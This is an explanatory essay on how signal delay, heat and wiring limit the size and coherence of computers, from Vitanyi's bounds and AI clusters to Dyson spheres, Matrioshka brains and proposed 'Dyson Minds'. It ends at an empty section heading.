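### Vitanyi on exponential machines and long wires

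In the 1980s, some computer scientists described parallel machines in which communication took one step regardless of distance. In one design, the processors form a tree. The top processor passes a copy of the problem to two others, each of these passes it to two more, and after n levels 2ⁿ processors each test one candidate solution. The answers then travel back up the tree. In this model, the machine solves problems such as the travelling salesman's (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) in a number of steps proportional to n, whereas all known methods for a single processor take exponential time in the worst case.

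Vitanyi (1986), in *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, showed why nobody can build such a machine. If each processor has a volume of one unit, 2ⁿ of them fill at least a sphere of radius

R = (3 × 2ⁿ / 4π)^(1/3)

Every processor in the machine is at least a distance R from some other processor, so a computation that uses them all takes time at least proportional to 2^(n/3). That eventually exceeds any polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

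Suppose each processor is a cube one micrometre wide, and ignore the machine's weight. For n = 100, the sphere has a radius of 6.7 kilometres, which light covers in 22 microseconds. For n = 200, light takes 2.8 days to cover the radius, and for n = 300, it takes about 83 million years.

The result assumes three-dimensional space, a minimum processor size and an algorithm that uses every processor. It still allows enormous speedups, since 22 microseconds is a very short time to test 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. A machine with fewer processors, each testing many candidates, could finish a large search sooner because it would be smaller. But under Fisher's bound, 2ⁿ steps of work still take time at least proportional to 2^(n/4), which is exponential in n.

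The argument also applies to machines with fewer processors. Theorists often count a problem of size n as highly parallelizable if nᵃ processors, for some constant a, can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. Vitanyi's bound for nᵃ processors is n^(a/3), which is much longer than that for large n. According to Stout, for example, sorting n items with one item per processor takes a time proportional to n^(1/3) in three dimensions and n^(1/2) in a plane.

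A year later, Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers (Revised & Expanded)*, examined wire length in the binary n-cube, a popular network of the time. It links each of 2ⁿ processors to n others, so that no message needs more than n links. Even if the processors are packed as tightly as possible, into a sphere of radius R, at least seven eighths of them are R/2 or more away from any given one. The average distance to another processor is therefore at least 7R/16, which a message covers in at most n links. All links in this network are equivalent, so shortening some lengthens others. Vitanyi proved that the average link must be at least 7R/(16n) long.

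In units of one processor's width, that is at least 9 for a billion processors and 4,700 for a billion billion. The bound is uninformative for small machines. For the Connection Machine, a commercial computer of the 1980s that linked 4,096 chips in this way, it gives an average of at least 0.4 chip widths. The proof allows wires to have no volume and to pass through anything, so it covers optical links too, and wires that take up space make the problem worse.

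Vitanyi concluded that no network with equivalent links and very short routes can grow indefinitely without longer wires. Meshes, in which each processor connects only to its neighbours, avoid this limit but have long routes. A tree avoids it too, because most of its links are near the bottom, where they are short. Brains similarly combine many short connections with a few long ones, so the theorem does not rule out a very large brain-like network with short connections on average. The signal delay on the few long connections would still increase with their length.

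### Bilardi and Preparata on the speedup that remains

Bilardi and Preparata (1993), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, considered a future in which engineers have reached the physical limits on component size and signal speed. Milani, in *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines*, a thesis that Bilardi supervised, explains that the only way to get more performance at that point is to build a larger machine. Bilardi and Preparata found that such a machine scales only if it consists of modules of limited size, each synchronized internally and connected to its neighbours, as in a square mesh.

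Their work also implies that P processors can be more than P times as fast as one. The usual argument for a limit of P is that one processor could imitate all of them in turn, but this limit holds only if the single processor can reach everything in its memory equally quickly. In a real machine, a larger memory is wider, so an average fetch from it takes longer.

Suppose one processor fetches words from random places in a square memory that holds a trillion words, a million on each side. A second machine divides the same memory among a million processors, each with its own square of a thousand by a thousand words, so each fetch covers a thousandth of the distance. If the job divides into a million local jobs, and signal travel takes up nearly all the time, the second machine is up to a billion times faster. The advantage is smaller if the single processor can keep the data it is using close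 by.

*Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (Bilardi and Preparata, 1995) proved that speedups greater than the number of processors are possible on lines and two-dimensional meshes. A companion paper, *Lower bounds to processor-time tradeoffs under bounded-speed message propagation* (1995), proved matching lower bounds, which show that the extra speedup is inherent in the machines rather than the result of a poor choice of single-processor program. The extra speedup depends on locality, meaning that each processor mostly uses data stored nearby.

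A processor can also hide latency by sending many requests at once, so that the waits overlap. Bilardi and Preparata (1993) called this ultimately infeasible. Bilardi (2024) gives a more detailed analysis in *Scalability of Architectures and Algorithms under Fundamental Constraints*, where the result depends on the program. A matrix multiplication program can work out in advance which data it will need, so the average time per instruction need not grow with the size of the memory. Overlapping fails when the result of one fetch determines the address of the next, because each request then has to wait for the previous reply.

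### Amdahl's law

Some parts of a job cannot be divided at all. In 1967 Amdahl argued that these parts limit the benefit of adding processors, and others later turned the argument into a formula, according to *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017). If a fraction α of the job can be divided among P processors and the rest cannot, the speedup is

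1 / ((1 − α) + α/P)

If a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 99 of those hours can be divided among processors, a hundred processors finish it in 1.99 hours, about 50 times faster. Ten thousand processors take 1.01 hours, about 99 times faster. No number of processors can make the job more than 100 times faster, because one hour of the work can't be divided. *Finally, how many efficiencies supercomputers have?* (2020) gives the general limit as 1/(1 − α), where α is the fraction of the work that can be divided.

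The formula assumes that the divided parts are equally long, that there is one for each processor, and that coordination takes no time. The last assumption is false because signals take time to travel. *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* counts this time as part of the work that cannot be divided. It uses a possibly optimistic figure of 2 microseconds, or 2,000 clock periods of one nanosecond each, for signal travel in a supercomputer.

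Suppose the whole 100-hour job could be divided perfectly, except that the processors sometimes have to stop and wait 2 microseconds for a signal. One such wait makes no practical difference, but a billion in sequence add up to 2,000 seconds and limit the speedup to a factor of 180. The machine is the same size in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the processors have to wait.

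Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that larger machines should be given larger problems, so that the divisible part of the work grows with the number of processors. Markov points out that Fisher's bound undermines the resulting promise of unlimited proportional speedup, because signals have to travel farther in a larger machine.

### Brown's reply and three kinds of problem

In an online discussion in November 1999, Robert Bradbury argued that gravity limits the scale of computing devices. Brown (1999), in *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, answered that neither gravity nor delay does much to limit the useful size of a computing system. Brown conceded that delay limits how much hardware can work on "a single closely-coupled problem", but thought that most really hard problems do not need close synchronization. For such problems, the time a message takes to cross the machine only has to be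 a reasonably small fraction of the time needed to solve the problem.

Signal delay matters little in an independent search, such as testing possible keys to a code, if each processor's computation takes much longer than the signals' travel. A coordinator at the centre sends out the problem, each processor tests its own share of the candidates, and any processor that succeeds reports back. In a machine as wide as the Earth, signals take about 0.04 seconds to travel out and back, which is negligible in a search that lasts hours. The delay is not negligible in Vitanyi's tree machine, where each processor tests only one candidate and the travel takes far longer than the test. Using fewer processors and giving each a larger share makes the delay small relative to the computation, and also shortens the total time if the search is large enough.

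For simulations in which only neighbours exchange data, Brown's condition is stricter than necessary. In a simple weather model, each processor handles one patch of the atmosphere and at every step needs the latest values from the adjacent patches. The distance between neighbours stays the same as the machine grows, so a machine with twice as many processors can simulate twice the area at the same speed. After a thousand steps, only patches up to a thousand places away can have affected a given patch. A large enough machine could finish the simulation before a signal could cross it, and would need long-distance messages only to collect the results.

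Many simulations are more tightly coupled than this. Karp and colleagues examine the conjugate gradient method, a common way to solve large systems of equations, which needs sums over the entire machine at every iteration. If each iteration required one such sum, signal travel would take 12 hours over a million iterations on an Earth-sized machine. Training a neural network is usually similar, because the chips combine their results at every step.

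Tightly coupled reasoning consists of long chains of steps, each of which depends on the one before and may need information from anywhere in the machine. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) explains that such a job takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, even with unlimited processors. Each time the chain runs between distant parts of the machine, the signal's travel time adds a delay.

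Planning can be coupled in this way when many machines each hold part of the data, because the best choice now may depend on rewards many moves later. *Locality, Not Spectral Mixing, Governs Direct Propagation in Distributed Offline Dynamic Programming* (2026) proves that, for this problem, a method with guaranteed accuracy needs at least as many rounds of messages as the number of links the relevant information has to cross, however large each message can be. How far away information remains relevant depends on the accuracy required and on how much the plan discounts later rewards.

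Brown's condition is too weak for this kind of problem because the solution time already includes the signal delays. Suppose a chain has a million steps, and each needs a result from the opposite side of an Earth-sized machine. The signals take 12 hours in total. A single crossing takes at most a millionth of the solution time, so the condition is easily met, yet the machine may spend nearly all its time waiting. In a machine 30 centimetres wide, a million crossings would take one millisecond. The crossing time has to be short compared with the interval between exchanges, and the latency ratio measures this.

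One remedy is to run the chain in a small core and use the rest of the machine for something else. This works if the core has enough memory and processing power for each step, or if the program knows what distant data it will need early enough to request it in advance. Brown's reply therefore fails when neither condition holds.

It is unclear how many hard problems are like this. Brown gives no evidence for "most". Markov wrote in 2014 that communication and synchronization limited many parallel computations then in use, apart from multimedia processing and web search. Theorists conjecture that some problems with efficient sequential solutions have no highly parallel ones, but nobody has proved it. *Intrinsic Sequentiality in P* (2026) proves that one problem needs time proportional to the number of steps in its chain, but the problem's definition requires information to pass from relay to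 relay, so the result is little evidence of how common such chains are in other problems.

Brown also argued that a superintelligent civilization would have many things to think about at once. Independent problems can occupy any amount of hardware, so this is a good reason to expect very large computing systems, but the extra hardware does not make any single chain of reasoning faster. Brown expected the amount of space such a civilization occupies to depend on a trade-off between more computing resources and social coherence.

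## Why heat and wiring force powerful computers to spread out

Heat and wiring both push a powerful computer towards a larger size, and so towards longer signal delays. Its hardware gives off heat, which has to leave through the machine's surface, and its parts need connections, which take up space. These constraints limit how far designers can shorten delays by packing more computing power into each cubic centimetre, although the laws of physics allow far denser computers than anyone has built.

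### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that one kilogram of matter could compute in a volume of one litre. The calculation rests on a theorem of quantum mechanics by Margolus and Levitin. A system with average energy E takes at least a time of

t = πħ/2E

to change into a clearly distinguishable state, for example to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. More energy allows faster steps. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates does not raise this total, because each gate then works more slowly.

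Lloyd estimates the memory from the number of distinct states the matter can take, and gets 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. In that state, the matter is a plasma at about 590 million degrees. Dividing the operations per second by the number of bits gives one flip per bit every 3.9 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Light takes 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the ten centimetres of the machine, so each bit can flip 8.5 billion times during one crossing. This number is the latency ratio for a cycle of one flip. Lloyd rounds it to 10¹⁰ and uses it to measure how parallel the computer is. *Black Hole Computers* (Lloyd and Ng, 2004) adds that a signal gets only about as far as the next particle during one flip, so regions of the machine work almost independently.

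Compressing the same kilogram changes this. The energy stays the same, and so does the number of operations per second, but a smaller volume holds fewer bits. Each bit therefore gets more energy and flips faster, while the crossing time shrinks even more. Compression can go no further than a black hole:

| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 cm across | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m in radius |
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
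| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Time to flip a bit | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁰ s | 7.1 × 10⁻³⁵ s |
| Time to cross | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ s |
| Latency ratio | 8.5 billion | 0.22 |

For the black hole, the crossing time is how long a signal takes to travel around its horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. This is only 0.22 times as long as a bit takes to flip, so the whole machine acts as one serial processor. But its memory shrinks by a factor of more than 500 trillion.

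The flip time and the crossing time both grow in proportion to the radius, so their ratio is the same for a black hole of any mass. Even at this extreme, then, a larger machine that acts as one unit has slower steps. A black hole with the mass of the Sun, about three kilometres in radius, would still act as one unit, but by Lloyd's formula each of its bits would flip only about 7,000 times a second.

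Nobody knows how to build a black-hole computer. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. It could deliver a result only if its radiation carries information about what went in.

Other physicists have questioned the speed limit itself. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems whose clock speed can become arbitrarily high relative to their energy, and argues that a true limit also requires limits on information density and signal speed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* instead derives bounds that are tighter than Lloyd's, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. Under either result, the one-litre machine would still not act as a unit, because faster flips would make it even more parallel and flips a thousand times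 slower would still leave a latency ratio of over 8 million.

Real computers are much slower than any of these limits. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes this, for conventional electronics, to the millions of electrons that move in each logic operation. Lloyd also considers a less extreme design made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits, and each could take part in 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. In the time light takes to cross ten centimetres, each bit could take part in about 330,000 operations, so a powerful computer can have a high latency ratio even when it fits on a desk.

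Heat is a more immediate problem. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If each of those 10⁴⁰ operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Lloyd's plasma computer might have to radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, from a box ten centimetres wide just to get rid of its errors.

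### The cooling bound

A machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg turns this into a maximum size. Suppose a sphere of radius R produces P watts per cubic metre, so that its total heat is (4/3)πR³P. A surface at temperature T can radiate at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The whole surface therefore radiates 4πR²σT⁴. Setting the two amounts equal gives

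R = 3σT⁴/P

This assumes that heat moves easily from the interior to the surface and that the sphere has no extra radiators.

Sandberg uses a temperature of 3,600 K, above which molecular materials would melt. With the post's assumption of 100 watts per cubic centimetre (10⁸ watts per cubic metre) for chip-like hardware, the largest radius is 29 centimetres. At the human brain's 14,300 watts per cubic metre, the radius limit is about 2 kilometres.

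These limits are generous because the maximum radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature. At 350 K (77 °C), closer to what present chips tolerate, every maximum radius shrinks by a factor of about 11,000, to 18 centimetres for the brain-like sphere and 0.026 millimetres for the chip-like one.

The coherence limit for a one-nanosecond cycle is a radius of 15 centimetres. At 3,600 K, the heat limit for a ball of chips is about twice that, so signal delay would restrict the size of a unified machine before heat did. At 350 K, the heat limit is thousands of times smaller than the coherence limit, so to build anything useful, a designer has to spread the hardware out, pump heat away from it, or run it more slowly.

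The total computing power of a passively cooled sphere depends even more steeply on temperature. If each cubic metre performs C computations per second, the sphere performs (4/3)πR³C in total. Substituting the largest allowed radius gives

36πσ³T¹²C/P³

Sandberg's post gives the coefficient as 108π, which is three times the correct value, but the powers of T and P are right. Doubling the temperature would allow 4,096 times as much computation if the hardware survived and worked equally well. The gain comes entirely from a larger sphere, which doesn't help a computation that has to stay synchronized.

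Pumped coolant can remove much more heat than radiation from the sphere's own surface, but the pipes take up space. Sandberg models this by supposing that each square metre of pipe cross-section can carry X watts. Every layer of the sphere must leave room for pipes that serve all the hardware deeper inside. If V is the volume of computing material within radius R, then

V′(R) = 4πR² − PV/X

For a large sphere, V approaches 4πR²X/P. The amount of hardware then grows only with the surface area, and its average density falls as 1/R.

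Sandberg's example uses quantum-dot logic, a proposed type of very small circuit that would produce 61,787 watts per cubic metre, and pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square metre. In a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, the formula allows about 20 million cubic metres of computing material, or 0.5 per cent of the volume. The post gives 7.7 million, which does not follow from the formula. Pipes fill the other 99.5 per cent, and signals have to travel past them.

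The model also leaves out the energy needed to pump coolant. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, argued that a fairly solid computer the size of Jupiter would waste most of its energy pumping coolant against friction, and favoured designs spread around a star.

### Slower hardware in a larger machine

The remaining option is to produce less heat. Ordinary logic gates discard information. For example, the output of an AND gate does not always reveal its two inputs. Reversible computing uses only operations whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs. Landauer's minimum does not apply to these operations, and the heat that remains is more like friction, which decreases as the operation slows down. Lloyd notes that engineers have built such electronic circuits and that they give off considerably less heat. Correcting errors still uses energy, because it involves erasing bits.

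The slide *Limit of Processing Rate in Reversible Machines* takes the energy wasted per operation to be inversely proportional to the operation's duration. Hardware running at half speed wastes half as much energy per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so its heat output falls to a quarter. In Sandberg's notation, running at √f of full speed reduces heat output to a fraction f, so hardware at about 3 per cent of full speed produces one thousandth of the heat.

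Sandberg applies this to the quantum-dot sphere at 3,600 K. The table adds an assumed full-speed cycle of one nanosecond, which gives the synchronized regions an actual size:

| | Full speed | About 3% of full speed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per cubic metre | 62 kW | 62 W | 1,000 times less |
| Largest radius | 470 m | 470 km | 1,000 times larger |
| Cycle time | 1 ns | 32 ns | 32 times longer |
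| Radius of a synchronized region | 15 cm | 4.7 m | 32 times larger |
| Number of such regions | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 30,000 times more |
| Latency ratio of the whole sphere | 3,100 | 99,000 | 32 times higher |

Each region contains about 30,000 times as much hardware as before and, despite the slower cycle, performs 1,000 times as many operations per second. The whole sphere has 30,000 times as many regions, so it is much less unified, but it performs about 30 million times as many operations per second.

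The slower computer is less unified only because the designer uses the saving in heat to make it larger, which raises its latency ratio. Running the original 470-metre sphere at 3 per cent of full speed would lower the ratio from 3,100 to about 100. When a reversible computer is always as large as its heat allows, its cycle time grows with √R and its crossing time grows with R, so its latency ratio grows with √R.

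The same reasoning gives the total rate of computation. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) finds that heat removal and power supply effectively confine an irreversible computer to the surface of its sphere, so its rate grows with R². For reversible computers, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) finds that the rate grows with R^(5/2), as Sandberg's numbers also imply. Doubling the radius multiplies the rate by 4 for an irreversible machine and by 5.7 for a reversible one. This advantage lasts until the machine approaches the size of the visible universe. *Reversibility in optimal scalable computer architectures* (Frank, 1998) had already argued that a three-dimensional mesh of reversible chips, buildable with the technology of the time, scales better than any possible irreversible computer.

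Anyone who wants the most computation from a given amount of cooling has reason to build a large, slow machine. Such a machine suits many separate calculations, but a long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one would take about 32 times longer on the slowed hardware, even if it stayed within one region.

### Wiring and the Zeus design

Connections also push processors apart. The best-known example is Zeus, a design for a planet-sized computer in an appendix to Sandberg's 1999 review. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) describes it as a sphere of diamond-like material, 18,000 kilometres in diameter and with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Those figures imply an average density of about 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, close to diamond's, so the sphere must be nearly solid.

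In Sandberg's design, the processors and memory form an outer layer 1.35 kilometres thick, which is only 0.045 per cent of the computer's volume. Optical links occupy the interior. They need this much space even though Sandberg assumed a sparse network, in which only 1 per cent of the links are long and most messages reach distant nodes through a short series of intermediate ones.

All the long links between nodes have to pass through the spherical surface just beneath the layer of nodes, and the area of that surface grows with R². If every node needs a fixed number of long links, each with a fixed cross-section, then once links fill the surface, the number of nodes cannot grow faster than R² either. A larger planet can therefore have a wider layer of processors but not a thicker one. If Zeus needed ten times as many long links per node, its layer could be only about 135 metres thick.

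The links take up space, which enlarges the machine and makes the wire lengths in Vitanyi's theorems longer still. Using thinner links or sending more data through each one would help, but neither would reduce the time light needs to cross the interior. The human cortex has a similar layout, with a sheet of cells over a core of long fibres.

Sandberg considered other arrangements, including nodes distributed around a central core, but judged that the surface layer used volume most efficiently and was the easiest to cool. If the entire layer consisted of the quantum-dot logic from Sandberg's later post, running at full speed, every square metre of the planet's surface would have to shed about 83 megawatts of heat. Without radiators larger than the planet, the surface would reach some 6,200 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. At 3 per cent of full speed it would be about 1,100 K. The processors,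 which the wiring already confines to a thin layer, would therefore have to run slowly to avoid melting.

Weight is another difficulty for a solid design. StatNano (2024) quotes Sandberg's warning that a planet-sized computer with too much of its mass in one place could collapse under its own weight.

Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus in a vacuum and longer in optical fibre, so the planet could act as one unit at most about 17 times a second, and only for operations that need no reply. With a one-nanosecond cycle, its latency ratio would be 60 million, so its nodes have to work fairly independently.

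### The size of an AI cluster

Engineers who build AI clusters, groups of chips that work on the same model, face a small-scale version of these problems. A cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips, announced in 2024, holds 72 processors in roughly 1.5 cubic metres and uses about 120 kilowatts. That is about 80 kilowatts per cubic metre, over five times the power density of a brain but less than a thousandth of the figure Sandberg assumed for solid chip material. Coolant channels, power equipment and cables take up much of the space between the chips.

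A cluster of 100,000 such processors would need about 1,400 cabinets and 170 megawatts. At Sandberg's density for chips, hardware using this much power would fit into a ball 1.5 metres across, which light crosses in 5 nanoseconds. But by the cooling bound, the ball could not radiate its heat away fast enough even at 3,600 K. The cabinets would fill a cube 13 metres wide if packed together. If each needs five square metres of floor, including aisles and cooling equipment, they fill a square hall 83 metres on a side. A signal in fibre takes about 0.4 microseconds to cross that hall, about 80 times as long as light would take to cross the ball.

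JUPITER, a supercomputer that began operating in Germany in September 2025, has a similar layout on a smaller scale. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *The Mission of Jupiter Supercomputer* reports that it takes up the floor space of four tennis courts and contains more than 260 kilometres of cable. Four courts cover about 1,000 square metres, the area of a square 32 metres on a side. A signal in fibre takes about 0.16 microseconds, or 160 cycles of a one-nanosecond clock, to cross that square, not counting any handling along the way.

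Cooling therefore affects communication as well as the electricity bill. If engineers can remove more heat from each cabinet, they can put more chips in it and use fewer cabinets. This shortens the cables between chips without changing the chips.

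## Planet-sized and star-sized computers

An AI cluster spreads over tens of metres partly to shed its heat. A computer powered by a whole star would have to spread over hundreds of millions of kilometres for the same reason. Most such designs start from the Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. It is a shell or swarm of machines that surrounds a star, absorbs its light and radiates the energy as heat. Nobody has built or found one, so the arguments about how such a computer would think are based on calculation.

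### Crossing times from planets to black holes

The table compares six systems by the time light takes to cross each one. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which light covers in 8.3 minutes.

| System | Radius | Edge-to-edge signal | Fastest rhythm the whole could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-sized sphere | 6,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 25 per second |
| Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 1 AU | 17 minutes | 87 per day |
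| Nested shells out to Pluto's orbit | 39.5 AU | 11 hours | 2 per day |
| Swarm around the Milky Way's central black hole | 100 AU | 28 hours | 6 per week |
| Computing dust cloud | 220 AU | 61 hours | 12 per month |
| Swarm one parsec from a brighter black hole | 206,000 AU | 6.5 years | 1 every 6.5 years |

If every part must also receive a reply within the cycle, the rhythms are half as fast. The time in the last row is twice the 3.3-year delay from the centre to the swarm.

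Heat largely determines these sizes. If a sphere absorbs a power L and its outer surface radiates all of it at temperature T, its radius is

R = √(L / 4πσT⁴)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Quadrupling the power therefore doubles the crossing time, and halving the temperature quadruples it.

This gives a designer who wants to reduce delay a reason to choose a dim source. A black hole's Eddington luminosity is roughly the brightness at which the pressure of its light starts to push infalling gas away. According to Curtis and colleagues, hardware at about 300 K would have to orbit a parsec away from a million-solar-mass black hole shining at that brightness. The Milky Way's central black hole shines at less than a millionth of its Eddington luminosity, so hardware could orbit it at about 100 AU. The delay would be 2,000 times shorter, but by the formula above the swarm would have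 about four million times less power.

### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

The best-known star-sized design is the Matrioshka brain, which Robert Bradbury named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of several Dyson spheres, one inside another. Bradbury (1999) explains in *Reversible computing & MBrains* that each shell runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it and radiates outward at a lower temperature. Each shell orbits as close to the star as its materials can stand, to shorten the delays between its machines.

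In a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain*, Bradbury described five to ten shells, the first inside Mercury's orbit and the last outside Pluto's. The hot inner shells would do most of the computing, while the cold outer ones would mostly store information. A processor near Mercury's orbit would wait about 11 hours for a file requested from Pluto's orbit, so the inner shells would have to keep copies of any data they were likely to need soon. Light takes more than six minutes to cross even a shell at Mercury's orbit.

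When someone on a mailing list suggested that a larger Matrioshka brain would think more slowly, Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, agreed that increasing its size brings diminishing returns. The thermodynamics of starlight shows how quickly these returns diminish.

Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit corresponds to an entropy of k_B ln 2, which the computer has to pass on to its surroundings. Starlight carries little entropy when it arrives, and the same energy carries much more when it leaves as cooler radiation. The difference limits how many bits the whole structure can erase per second:

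rate = (4L / 3k_B ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T_star)

Here T is the temperature of the outermost surface and T_star is the temperature of the star, about 5,770 K for the Sun. The formula follows from the entropy accounting in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, by the astronomer Wright (2023). An earlier paper by Wright, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), gives about 10⁴⁷ operations per second for a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, but leaves out the factor of 4/3.

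Moving the outer surface from Earth's orbit to Pluto's lowers its temperature from about 390 K to 63 K. The move multiplies the computing rate by 6.7, but signals take 40 times longer to cross the structure, and the surface to be built is about 1,600 times larger.

The formula contains no term for the number of shells. The inner shells erase some of the bits and the outer shells erase the rest, but the total is the same as for one shell at the outermost temperature. Wright therefore finds that nesting shells has little or no advantage for computation, and concludes that the best use of limited material is usually a very small, hot sphere. By the same formula, a sphere around the Sun at 1,000 K would do about a third as much computing as one at the Earth's distance, with a fortieth of the surface area. Light would cross the smaller sphere in 2.6 minutes instead of 17.

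Heat keeps the hardware from being too close to the star, but a shortage of material is a reason not to put it much farther out than necessary. Wright's 2020 paper gives an extreme example. At the Earth's distance, a sphere could turn at most 93 per cent of the sunlight into useful work. Raising this to 99 per cent with a larger, colder sphere of the same thickness would take material with 2.4 times the mass of the Sun.

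These results are for designs that maximize computation for a given mass, but Bradbury thought the best architecture depends on the problem. A problem that needs heavy communication might suit a group of cold, superconducting planetoids that run on far less power. Bradbury considered this case fairly realistic because the structure of the human brain suggests that communication may matter more than raw computation. A machine powered from outside could also be denser at the centre because it would have no star there, though Bradbury had not worked out what it would take to move power in and heat out.

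### Laughlin and Adams's dust cloud

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a different proposal by astrophysicists Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, with Darryl Seligman and Khaya Klanot. Late in its life, a star like the Sun swells and sheds large amounts of carbon-rich and silicate dust. The team suggests that an advanced civilization could turn the grains into tiny computers as they drift outward. The star would provide the energy and raw material, and would also move the material into position.

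Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the cloud a radius of 220 AU, a temperature of 150 to 200 K and roughly the mass of the Earth. Its grains would exchange wireless signals at frequencies that the dust hardly absorbs. The maximum rate is 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations per second, about 3,000 times the figure for the sphere around the Sun, mainly because the cloud's star is far brighter than the Sun. Entropy and communication would reduce the rate in practice.

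A reader of the article pointed out that a single request and reply across the cloud would take over 120 hours, and that such a brain might think very slowly. The cloud's short life makes this delay a more serious handicap. The team calculates that the civilization would have to rebuild the computer every 300 years because the dust keeps flowing outward. A signal can cross the cloud about 43,000 times in that period, which is roughly the number of cycles a human brain goes through in three hours at a rhythm of four per second. The rebuilt cloud could presumably take over the old one's data, but the star's dusty phase lasts only some 10,000 years, or about 1.4 million crossings.

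Within those limits, the cloud would still perform around 7 × 10⁵⁵ bit operations in the time a signal takes to cross it, so it would be best suited to calculations that can run separately.

### Fast and slow layers in a Dyson Mind

The Dyson Minds workshop, whose report appeared in April 2026, gave more attention to how a system with such delays might organize its thinking. Its participants assumed that a swarm around a massive black hole would probably never be tightly synchronized, so its designers should make it work without tight synchronization. Curtis and colleagues use the phrase "map locally, reduce rarely" for the resulting mix of local work and infrequent exchange.

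They propose several layers of control. Fast controllers sit beside the energy collectors and radiators, each ring of machines has a handful of coordinators, and a global synchronizer works above them if the mind needs to be coherent. The slow layers shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones, which do most of the computing. In the 100 AU swarm from the table, a cluster 300 kilometres wide could act as a unit a thousand times a second, completing 100 million of these cycles while one signal crossed the swarm.

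Two families of algorithms suit this arrangement. Evolutionary algorithms test many candidate solutions, keep the better ones and occasionally recombine them. Different regions of a swarm could run their own populations and exchange candidates when their orbits brought them close together, and the failure of one machine would do little harm. In a mixture of experts, a gating mechanism sends each problem to a specialized model suited to it. The experts in a swarm could work for long periods without outside input.

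Curtis and colleagues warn that this autonomy makes the second approach a poor choice for anyone who wants a single coherent mind. Evolutionary algorithms seem to face a similar objection, since they benefit from regions that develop differently. The methods that cope best with delay therefore also let the parts of the system diverge.

Orbiting machines that are neighbours now will later be far apart, a problem that a solid planet does not have. One solution is to keep each piece of information in a fixed place by having every machine pass its data to the one behind it as it moves on. This would preserve the layout of the computation, but the constant transmission and error correction would use a large share of the power.

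Couriers on elongated or steeply tilted orbits could carry bulk data to distant parts of the swarm, while short, urgent messages went by radio or laser. The couriers would have to pass other machines at high speed and could collide with them.

### Coherent minds, incoherent minds and the maximum size

Curtis and colleagues divide Dyson Minds into coherent and incoherent ones. In a coherent mind, the computing and its supporting machinery remain part of a single entity. An incoherent mind is more like an ecosystem of agents of different sizes, which cooperate or compete and may share only minimal communication protocols. These agents could still show collective memory and purpose, as an ant colony does. Curtis and colleagues treat the question of coherence as separate from whether somebody designed the mind or it emerged on its own. They also allow for mixtures, such as a coherent mind that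 isolates part of itself.

A coherent mind may arguably have no maximum size if its architecture adapts to delay by making global decisions less often. For example, a swarm two parsecs across could revise its overall plan every 13 years, after each part had sent a report and received a reply.

During one 30,000-year orbit, however, a signal can cross the swarm only about 4,600 times. A human brain running at four cycles per second completes that many cycles in 19 minutes. The slow layer cannot correct anything that a fast layer starts and finishes between two messages. It can only set goals in advance and rely on the parts to keep to them.

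Keeping goals stable for that long therefore matters as much as sending signals. A part that completes a thousand cycles a second goes through about 200 billion of them while one message crosses the swarm, so its aims have plenty of time to change. The report states that building a coherent mind would take extraordinary continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years, and it describes how part of an incoherent mind might reveal its location against the wishes of the rest. But it does not explain how an architecture could keep its parts aligned between messages. The claim that size has no limit thus depends on an unsolved engineering problem, although no known law of physics rules out a solution.

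### The argument that fast minds stay small

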